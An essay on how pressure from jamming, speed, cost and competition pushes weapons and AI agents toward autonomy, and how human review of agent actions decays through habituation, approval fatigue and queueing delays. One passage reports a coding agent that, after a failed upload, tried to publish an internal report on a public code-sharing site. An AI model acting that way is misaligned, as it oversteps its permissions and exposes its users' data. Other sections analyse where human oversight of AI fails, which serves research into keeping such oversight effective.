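Some illustrative numbers show how sensitive the choice can be. Suppose a remote pilot hits the target 60% of the time when the link holds and never when it fails. An autonomous mode hits 30% of the time regardless of the link. If the link holds with probability p, the pilot's overall hit rate is 0.6p, and autonomy does better when

0.6p < 0.3, or p < 0.5.

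If the link holds 52% of the time, the pilot hits with 31.2% of drones and the commander should keep the pilot. If the enemy then jams four more flights in every hundred, the link holds 48% of the time, the pilot's hit rate falls to 28.8%, and the commander should switch to autonomy.

Suppose the autonomous mode also has a 5% chance of striking something it should not, and the commander counts each wrong strike as minus two hits. The mode's value falls to 0.3 − (0.05 × 2) = 0.2, and the switch point falls to 0.2/0.6, or one third. A commander who counts a wrong strike as minus six hits would never switch, because the mode would be worth nothing. If better software raised the autonomous hit rate to 45% and the penalty stayed at two hits, the switch point would rise to 58%.

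This assumes that the commander must pick one mode for every flight, but many drones can leave the pilot in charge while the link holds and let the software take over when it fails. In the example with the smaller penalty, an autonomous attempt is worth 0.2 hits and a drone with no link and no software is worth nothing, so the fallback is useful at any level of jamming. The share of attacks that software finishes then rises in proportion to the share of links that fail. The same pressure can therefore change an army's use of autonomy abruptly if it sets one rule for its whole fleet, or gradually if its drones switch one at a time.

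### Speed

Even an unjammed communications link delays a weapon's response to its operator's command. *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer, 2016) lists removing this delay among the main attractions of autonomy.

When combat speeds up, a better communications link or a larger staff doesn't give people more time to decide. Whether a person is fast enough depends on the opponent, so someone who takes five seconds to decide is too slow if the other side's machine takes two. *Letting Go of the Loop* (Heins, 2018), a paper written by an Air Force major for the US Naval War College, argues that an enemy might automate killing to make decisions faster than American forces could react, and that the United States would then have to do the same or risk losing. Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) reports that Chinese military academics have speculated about a "battlefield singularity",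 when combat becomes too fast for human decisions. The article warns that this could also lead to a "flash war", in which accidents escalate before anyone can stop them.

The evidence from Ukraine supports the argument about jamming better than the argument about speed. When a drone is hunting fuel lorries 150 kilometres behind the front, someone usually has time to look at the picture. Speed is a much stronger reason to automate missile defences than to automate attacks on lorries.

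### More drones than pilots

Ukraine made an estimated four million robotic and autonomous systems in 2025 and is on track for five to six million in 2026, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Pilots are harder to find. A Ukrainian drone operator told the Kyiv Independent that a Russian drive to recruit students as drone operators had reached only 16% of its target after four months. Ukraine has a smaller population to draw on than Russia, and CSIS found that Ukrainian officers saw replacing soldiers with machines as necessary. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) describes Russian forces locating and attacking drone pilots to push them further from the front, which shortens the reach of their drones.

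Automation helps because it reduces the skill and attention that each drone needs. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying by hand took extensive practice. The Azov officer says AI allows the unit to launch several drones at once.

Operators are less able to step in when they have little training or supervise several drones at once. A soldier who trained for one afternoon can mark a lorry on a screen, but probably cannot fly the approach by hand if the software locks on to an ambulance. A soldier who supervises four drones has less time for each. An autonomy scale applied to one drone at a time would not measure either problem.

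### Cost

CSIS found that autonomous navigation often allowed one or two drones to do the work of eight or nine. Suppose an army uses eight ordinary drones per target at $350 each, for a total of $2,800. Replacing them with two guided drones saves money as long as each costs less than $1,400, which leaves almost $1,050 per drone for guidance.

The savings can be larger for bigger weapons. The Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses against supply lines, costs under $10,000 to produce, according to Horowitz and colleagues. The Kyiv Independent gives a price of around $5,000, compared with about $68,000 for the Russian Lancet, which has a similar range and warhead. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues expected some uncrewed aircraft to cost a tenth to a hundredth as much as the crewed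 aircraft they could replace.

Cost pressure mainly leaves the commander knowing less about how the weapon will behave. Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets, so that the software runs on cheap chips and engineers can update it quickly. CSIS treats this as a strength, and it is one when the enemy keeps adapting. After the recent strikes on supply routes, for example, some Russian lorries appeared with white zebra stripes and swirls, in an apparent attempt to confuse the drones' software. But quick updates also create the problem that Wood and Hamilton describe, in which software changes faster than testers can keep up.

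### The fear that a rival has already automated

In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, said that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines except where events move faster than humans can react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he added, in remarks quoted by Sauer, that the country might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines" and would then have to decide how best to compete. A commander who believes an enemy is more willing to delegate keeps the formal authority to refuse automation but may feel unable to refuse it.

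Fear of what an enemy might build can add to the pressure for autonomy even when the evidence is poor. One of Heins's main examples is a Chinese company's vehicle that supposedly kills 40 mosquitoes a second with a laser. He uses it to suggest what an enemy could build on a larger scale, but concedes in a footnote that there appears to be no proof it works beyond promotional material. The evidence about Russia is firmer. The Institute for the Study of War found that both Russia and Ukraine had been increasing their work on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, and *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) examines Russia's policies and development in detail.

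The situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell in the table below lists side A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B is restrained | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A is restrained** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and 1 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by automating, and the same is true for B. So both automate and get 2 each, although they would both have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had held back.

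A large enough penalty would remove the incentive to automate. If sanctions, lost allies or friendly fire took 1.5 points from any side that automated, automating would yield 2.5 instead of 4 against a restrained opponent and 0.5 instead of 2 against an automated one. Restraint would then yield more against either opponent.

Repeated play can also sustain restraint. Suppose each side holds back until the other automates, and then automates for good. If each side notices cheating after one round, cheating gains one point in the first round and loses one in every later round. Restraint then pays if each side values the next round at least half as much as the current one. If noticing takes ten rounds, each side must value the next round at least about 93% as much, because the tenth power of that number must be at least one half. Dasdan (2025) also stresses the need for patience and observable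 behaviour in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, and argues that AI development does not meet these requirements.

Verification matters most here and is difficult. Sauer, who favours a ban on autonomous weapons, points out that full autonomy may require only flipping a software switch, and asks how anyone could tell whether a weapon was operating autonomously at a given time.

Dasdan offers the war in Ukraine as evidence for the trap, because both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This shows a race in numbers but not in autonomy, since a person could have flown every one of those drones. The table may also be wrong about Ukraine's interests. A country with fewer soldiers than its enemy might prefer a war in which both sides automate to one in which neither does. It would then not be in the trap, and would not want a treaty against automation even if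 inspections were perfect.

### Autonomous modes that are already installed

The Azov officer told The War Zone that the AI in the unit's drones can recognise and attack a target without an operator. Usually a person makes the final decision, because the unit does not want to rely too much on AI. But the officer said the whole process can happen without human involvement "if necessary".

This is a dormant autonomous mode, one that a weapon has but its users do not normally allow, so the weapon's capability exceeds its permission. Once the mode is installed, a commander who sees a slight rise in link failures can change the rule for the whole fleet within a day. If the army first had to design, buy and test a new weapon, the same pressure would take years to increase autonomy, and officials would have several chances to object.

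Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reports a defence source's figure of more than 10,000 Hornets used in about three months, with AI guidance and targeting in the majority of strikes. Operators may still have approved these strikes, but a single change of policy could affect this many weapons.

Commanders could switch the mode off just as fast, but under the payoffs in the table they have little reason to while the enemy's stays on. A dormant mode also makes it harder for an enemy to believe that the other side is showing restraint. Russian engineers who examine a captured drone may learn what its software can do, but not what orders its operators had. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used such modes in combat.

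### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic tried to limit what the US military could do with its Claude AI models. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the military already used Claude extensively, for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Anthropic's contract terms and technical safeguards ruled out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted both limits removed.

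Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was largely practical. He said that frontier AI systems are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Fortune, 2026). In a second Fortune (2026) report, he said that Anthropic could not in good conscience accept the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic said the Pentagon's new contract language had "made virtually no progress" on preventing either use.

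Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, and did not want to use AI to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". According to Common Dreams, he called the story to the contrary fake. The Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. DW also reports that Amodei said military decisions belong to the department, not private companies, but that in a few cases AI can undermine democratic values.

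The two sides' stated aims on autonomous weapons were fairly close, and they disagreed mainly about who should set the limit. Parnell's assurance was narrower than it may sound. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so "any lawful purpose" could include them. A weapon that a person activates also has some human involvement, even if it then picks its own targets. Amodei's objection was based on reliability, so it gets weaker as the models improve.

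The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. A federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful in August. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The 2–1 majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to see continued use of Claude as a national-security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

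A supplier that refuses alone is like the restrained player who gets 1 in the table, because it loses business and a less restrictive rival can take its place. It would lose less business if its rivals also refused. Fortune reported that in February more than 100 Google workers asked their company for similar limits.

### Software agents

Companies that use AI agents face most of the same pressures, except for jamming. Suppose an agent proposes a change to a program every minute and a developer needs five minutes to check one. If every change needs approval, the company gets 12 changes an hour instead of 60. It can hire four more developers, let the agent wait, or stop checking most changes, which is the cheapest option as long as nothing goes wrong.

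Competition makes it harder for firms to wait for human review. Dasdan argues that each firm gains by turning higher productivity into more output, whatever its rivals do, and reports from experience in the software industry that managers often demand more output while cutting the number of engineers. His argument is about working hours, but it also applies to review. A firm that checks every change may lose customers to one that checks a tenth of them, even if both would prefer that every firm checked everything. The pressure should be weaker where mistakes are easy to undo, or where customers can recognize careful work and will pay for it.

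### Why commanders still keep people in the loop

Ukraine has faced nearly all of these pressures for years and has mostly kept human approval, so they are not irresistible. CSIS reports that in December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and aerial drones and no infantry, but people operated all the machines remotely. The CSIS study found that humans still made the engagement decisions, and its author told GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not in use there, at least not yet. The Azov officer described a similar policy in 2026, with far more capable drones.

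Part of the explanation in 2025 was that the technology was not good enough. CSIS mentions sensors that failed in bad weather and software that lost fast or camouflaged targets. The technology is improving, and Ukraine intends to increase autonomy. Its officers told CSIS they wanted as much autonomy as was useful, with human input limited to decisions to engage.

Other reasons to keep human control may last longer. Commanders answer for what their weapons do, and even Heins, who wants them to give up some control, says they are right to be wary. An autonomous weapon can also attack its own side faster than anyone can intervene. Sauer thinks this risk alone gives militaries an incentive to keep people in the chain of decisions. In the link-loss example, a strike on friendly troops might well count as minus ten hits or more, which would make the autonomous mode worse than leaving the drone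 on the ground.

A target's importance may also affect whether a person controls the drone. Rozouvan cites a Russian security source who told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia fly pre-programmed routes, but that a certain percentage, aimed at high-value targets, remain under active control. The account comes from a hostile source and deserves some caution, but if it is right, Ukraine reserves its scarce pilots and communication links for the strikes where a mistake would do it the most harm, and automates the rest.

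## How human oversight weakens while the official level stays the same

A rule that a person must approve each action can stay in place despite pressure to automate and still give less protection each year. Suppose a developer reviews 20 changes a day proposed by a coding agent. At first, one change in five contains a fault, so the developer expects trouble, reads closely, and catches 18 of the 20 faults in a five-day week.

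Then the agent improves until only one change in a hundred is faulty. The developer now gets about one faulty change a week. Nearly every check finds nothing, so the checks get shorter, and the developer gets less practice at spotting faults. A manager sees that reviews are quick and seldom find anything, and raises the load to 60 changes a day. In an eight-hour day, that cuts the time available for each change from 24 minutes to 8. Three faulty changes now arrive each week, and the developer catches one of them.

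Two faults a week still get through, as at the start, so nobody has a reason to complain. But the developer's catch rate has fallen from 90% to 33%. If a bad update then made one change in ten faulty, the developer would face 30 faults a week and miss 20. The developer's nominal control and the agent's autonomy level would still be the same as at the start. The agent's improvement hides this gradual loss of control. The same process across a whole economy is part of what some writers call gradual disempowerment.

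Software companies provide good evidence for the last step, the growing load on each reviewer. AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, with human developers reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day and often run several sessions at once, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

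### Automation bias and fading attention

Psychologists studied two of the weaknesses behind this process long before AI agents existed. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that pointed out events needing a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always right.

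Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of events. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly to only 59%, although both groups had the same gauge readings. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

Attention also declines during long monitoring, even when there is no machine advice to trust. In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could usefully search for submarines. For *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small jumps, one per second, for two hours. The pointer made a double jump twelve times every half-hour, and the volunteers had to press a key each time. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the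 first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

Both experiments took place within a single session, so they cannot show what happens to someone who reviews a machine's work for months. They do show that oversight can be weak without a long decline, because the students with the aid had not used it for years and grown complacent. Haste can also weaken oversight, as when Israeli officers reportedly approved AI-suggested targets in Gaza after about 20 seconds each.

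### Reviewers of agent-written code

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a decline in human oversight over seven months of 2025. They studied 11,429 reviews on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, written by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. A pull request is a proposed change that somebody must accept before it enters the project.

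Yu and colleagues sorted the reviews by the reviewer's experience and divided them into deciles. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first decile to 42.4% in the tenth, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. (The remaining reviews were comments without a verdict.) Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Comparing the first half of each person's reviews with the second half shows a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. By this measure, 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change.

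Three checks support the view that experience with agents caused the shift:

- When Yu and colleagues modelled approval on both experience and calendar date, experience predicted it and the date contributed very little.
- The typical pull request did not get smaller, so reviewers were not approving more because they had less to read.
- Reviewers did not become more lenient towards people. In January they approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of those that humans wrote in the same projects. By June the human figure had fallen to 29.1%, and agents were about ten percentage points ahead.

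Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good experiences to trust agents more, approved more pull requests to deal with growing backlogs, or stopped looking closely out of habit. The typical wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues. They favour habit under a growing workload, because reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to write fewer comments. They argue that reviewers who had only become more trusting would have inspected the code as thoroughly as before.

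The drop in comments is weaker evidence of declining oversight than it looks. Reviewers comment mostly on problems, so better code would attract fewer comments even from someone who read every line.

The study's main gap is that it doesn't measure whether the code improved, a limitation Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The code may have improved, since all four main agents received updates in 2025. The check on calendar dates helps only a little, because reviewers gain experience as time passes, and half of them wrote 17 reviews or fewer. Some reviewers probably also assign the agents' tasks. If they learned which tasks an agent does well, the code they received would improve with their experience, whatever the date.

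The table shows why approval rates are not enough to determine whether human oversight has weakened. It compares 100 hypothetical pull requests at the start with 100 more some months later, under two assumptions about what changed.

| | Start | Later, if the agent improved | Later, if the reviewer got careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty pull requests | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Faults the reviewer stops | 30 | 15 | 15 |
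| Faults that get through | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| Approvals | 70 | 85 | 85 |

Approvals rise from 70 to 85 in both cases, but the number of faults that get through halves in one and more than doubles in the other.

### Automatic approval and interruptions

Developers review a pull request after the agent has finished writing the code. A developer who works directly with an agent can also control it while it works. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people do this with Claude Code, its coding agent. At the time, the program asked for permission before each action by default, but users could set it to approve every action automatically.

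New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported. Among users with at least 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often. People with about ten sessions' experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn is the work that Claude does between a user's message and its next stop.)

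The longest turns, one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was steady, without a jump at each new model, which Anthropic took as a sign that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which people stop reviewing each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the numbers have other possible explanations. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, includes Anthropic's caution that some users may have changed a default setting to suit preferences they already had. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more than most from the start.

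Longer turns could also explain the increase in interruptions. If a user is equally likely to interrupt in any given minute, turns about 1.8 times as long would raise the rate from 5% to 9%. Interrupting is also the only way for a user who has turned off approval prompts to stop the agent in the middle of a turn.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets at least some commands run without a prompt.

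People could approve 97% of approval prompts and still read each one. Anthropic reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, which would mean about 10,000 approval prompts a year if they saw ten an hour. If one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse about ten a year and approve 99.9%.

To find out how people respond to a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

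The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But the testers let through about 83% of the commands even early on, before fatigue had much time to build up, so most of them had little effective control to begin with.

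Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated classifier, a program that blocks actions it rates as too risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053. The testers refused only 6 of the commands it let through, so adding human review to the classifier would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

Real users may well be more careful than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a database were deleted. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures for early and late prompts come from different people. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It used the findings to justify making the classifier the default on most of its plans in August, and it says that fewer interruptions let Claude work for longer. Even so, real users would have to be several times as careful as the testers for the prompts to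 stop most dangerous commands.

The change of default brought the official level closer to what many users were already doing.

### What developers say about permission requests

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 others. About 70% of those who answered the questions on permissions said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. A third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a share that Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee was worried about permissions at first, but kept seeing similar requests and "stopped caring".

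The same respondents did distinguish between requests. About 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at anything unexpected. Most said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. If they do as they say, they are focusing their limited attention where mistakes would do the most harm.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code seem to be about as lax as other developers about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including reading passwords and other secrets, running destructive commands and connecting to outside services. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one of these types without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due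 to chance. Code review can miss the damage an action does, because an agent that reads a password file and sends it elsewhere may still produce a good program.

Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

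Both surveys relied on volunteers, and neither sample is representative. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept only 203 after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and a few from bots. People also tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true level of scrutiny is probably lower than reported. This bias matters less for comparisons between groups, unless one group exaggerates more than the other.

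### Decay or a sensible change of method

Checking less can be rational. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches three faults out of four, and a missed fault takes two hours to repair. Checking a faulty change then saves 90 minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile only if more than about 5.6% of changes are faulty. Once an agent's fault rate falls below that, checking every change wastes the developer's time. But if a fault would take 1,000 hours to repair, such as the loss of a customer database, checking is worthwhile if more than one change in 9,000 is faulty. A sensible developer would therefore accept easily undone edits without checking them, but keep reading commands that are hard to undo.

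Users seem to review plans more closely than individual actions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan may determine hundreds of later actions, so it is worth reviewing carefully, and people who click through a long series of commands may have thought hard about what the agent should be doing. However, an agent carrying out a good plan can still run a bad command. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A user who had approved a plan to share the report would have had no warning.

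The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, which was the most common reason. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Interruptions show that users are watching the direction of the work, but a command that deletes files may finish before anyone can interrupt it. Someone watching a 45-minute run for rare mistakes is also doing much the same job as Mackworth's volunteers.

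Wu and colleagues found no link between how much autonomy people gave agents and the safeguards they set up, such as restricted access or records of what the agent did, in any of the 110 combinations they tested. If people were moving sensibly from approval to supervision, those who gave agents more freedom should also have set up more safeguards. Developers who granted more autonomy were more likely to approve actions without close review. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would find it hard to catch later what they missed at the time.

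Some evidence from AI companies suggests that people are still closely involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved". *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models.

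People who have to keep correcting an agent are regularly reminded that it makes mistakes, and they stay in practice. This should slow the decline that the developer in the first example went through. But the 88% figure counts the changes that needed a person's help, not the faults people caught. A developer can steer an agent towards the right feature and never notice a security flaw in it. The protection will also shrink as agents improve, because it depends on their shortcomings.

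Weaker oversight looks like the better explanation for approvals of single actions, since people stopped about one dangerous command in seven in the only direct test. For code review the question is open, because a better agent would explain Yu and colleagues' results about as well as a less careful reviewer would.

To tell whether people have changed to a better method of oversight or their oversight is decaying, researchers need to measure the share of known faults that people stop before harm occurs, and follow the same people as they gain experience. They could plant harmless copies of real mistakes in an agent's work, some in each person's first weeks and some months later. Any way of stopping the fault should count, whether the person refuses a request, interrupts a run or rejects the finished code. People who have changed to a better method may refuse fewer single commands but should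 stop at least as many faults overall, especially the serious ones, while people whose oversight is decaying will stop fewer.

Such a test doesn't need to be very large, since detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40% takes about 95 planted faults at each stage. One early and one late fault for each of Yu and colleagues' 400 reviewers would have been more than enough. Planting faults in public projects without permission would be a bad idea. In 2021, the maintainers of Linux banned the University of Minnesota from contributing after its researchers sent them deliberately flawed code. A company could run the test on its own staff, as long as it removed each planted fault before the code went into use.

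## How time limits, workload and lost skill can end control suddenly

A reviewer who slowly becomes less careful misses a few more faults each month. A time limit is less forgiving, because a person who needs eleven seconds to stop a harm that arrives after ten might as well not be there. To prevent a harm, a person has to fit four intervals into the time available:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to send the command < time until harm

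The drone pilot with a ten-second countdown might need seven seconds to stop a strike: two to notice that the drone has locked on, three to identify the target, one to decide and one to get a cancel signal through. If lack of practice adds half a second a year to the time needed to identify the target, the pilot needs 9.5 seconds after five years and still stops every wrong strike, but needs ten seconds after six years and stops none. The results of the first five years would show no decline, although the margin had shrunk from three seconds to half a second.

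Real response times vary, so the pilot's chance of beating the ten-second countdown falls gradually as their average response time rises. The more consistent the pilot's times are, the more abruptly control fails. If the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one second, the pilot beats the countdown 98% of the time at an average of eight seconds, 50% at ten and 2% at twelve. With a standard deviation of three seconds, the figures are 75%, 50% and 25%.

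Better displays and faster links can help operators notice a problem and send a command sooner, but judgment is harder to speed up. In Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* (2020), the roboticist Noel Sharkey argues that people who take less than a minute to think overlook contradictory information and see what they expect to see. His example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computer reported five American missile launches in 1983. Petrov waited, distrusted the computer and reported that the alarm was false. The satellites had misidentified sunlight on clouds as rocket engines. A one-minute minimum seems too simple, since drivers brake for obstacles in far less time. But Petrov had to decide whether to believe his equipment, which probably takes longer than a reflex.

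### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its trading software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, described what happened that morning in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

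Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 the firm installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached that server switched on Power Peg, which kept trading because it could no longer detect when an order was complete.

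In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had turned into more than four million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others short. It lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had 89 minutes to notice the problem before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at 8:01, Knight's systems sent them 97 automatic e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

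After the market opened, senior staff quickly saw large positions growing, but they could not tell where the positions came from because the account that held them also collected positions from other sources. The monitoring screen lagged when volumes were high and did not show the account's limits. Staff also lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair the router while it went on trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg there too.

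The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to an automatic stop. If the positions grew at an even rate, they passed the limit in about one second, which is too fast for a person to enforce it, though a simple program could have. Staff could still have prevented most of the loss by disconnecting the router, even without understanding the fault. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting it after five minutes would have kept the total to about $51 million.

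Knight's collapse was abrupt, but the SEC found that the firm's safeguards had been inadequate since at least July 2011. That October, a trading desk mistakenly used test data for live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million, and Knight fixed only that particular problem. The case is therefore better evidence of how quickly a fault can do damage when a safeguard is missing than of good control suddenly disappearing. It also involved one firm's software, unlike market crashes that start when many firms' programs react to each other. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

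### When decisions queue

A person who approves an AI agent's actions has to make one small decision after another, rather than handle a single emergency as staff at Knight did, and each decision may have to wait for earlier ones.

Suppose a reviewer needs 20 seconds per decision on average, and so can clear three a minute. The simplest standard model of a queue, which mathematicians call M/M/1, has one server, requests that arrive at random and decision times that vary at random around their average. If λ requests arrive per minute, the average time from a request to its decision, in minutes, is

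1 / (3 − λ)

The last column of the table assumes that a decision is useless after two minutes, perhaps because nobody can undo the action by then.

| Requests per minute | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Decisions that take over two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 40 seconds | 5% |
| 2.1 | 70% | 67 seconds | 17% |
| 2.7 | 90% | 200 seconds | 55% |
| 2.9 | 97% | 600 seconds | 82% |
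| 3 or more | 100% in the long run | Grows without limit | Rises towards 100% |

Delays build up even below three requests a minute because requests arrive at random and sometimes bunch together, and the reviewer cannot save idle time from quiet periods for busy ones. Adding 0.2 requests a minute increases the average delay by six seconds when the starting rate is 1.5 a minute, but by almost seven minutes when it is 2.7.

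*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies a multi-operator version of this model to the decisions that agents pass to people. It treats oversight as ineffective once the average wait is longer than the time available to undo the action, which can happen well before the queue becomes unstable. Even this test is too lenient, because it uses an average. At 2.1 requests a minute, decisions arrive well within two minutes on average, but one in six comes too late.

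Three requests a minute is a tipping point, a value of a slowly changing condition beyond which a system moves quickly to a different state. Here, though, the change takes hours. At 3.5 requests a minute the backlog grows by about 30 an hour, so a request that arrives at the end of an eight-hour workday waits about 80 minutes. The ten-minute average at 2.9 requests a minute is also a long-run figure, which a reviewer who starts with an empty queue would take many hours to reach. A manager who watches the queue therefore has time to act. The model also assumes that requests arrive independently, so it greatly underestimates delays when one cause produces many requests at once, as when many cars in a driverless fleet need help from remote staff at the same time.

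Real reviewers may keep the backlog from growing by skimming, as many of the developers in the previous section did. If a reviewer who falls behind spends ten seconds per decision instead of 20, the average time to a decision at 2.9 requests a minute drops from ten minutes to 19 seconds. Every figure on the manager's screen improves, but the reviewer catches fewer faults.

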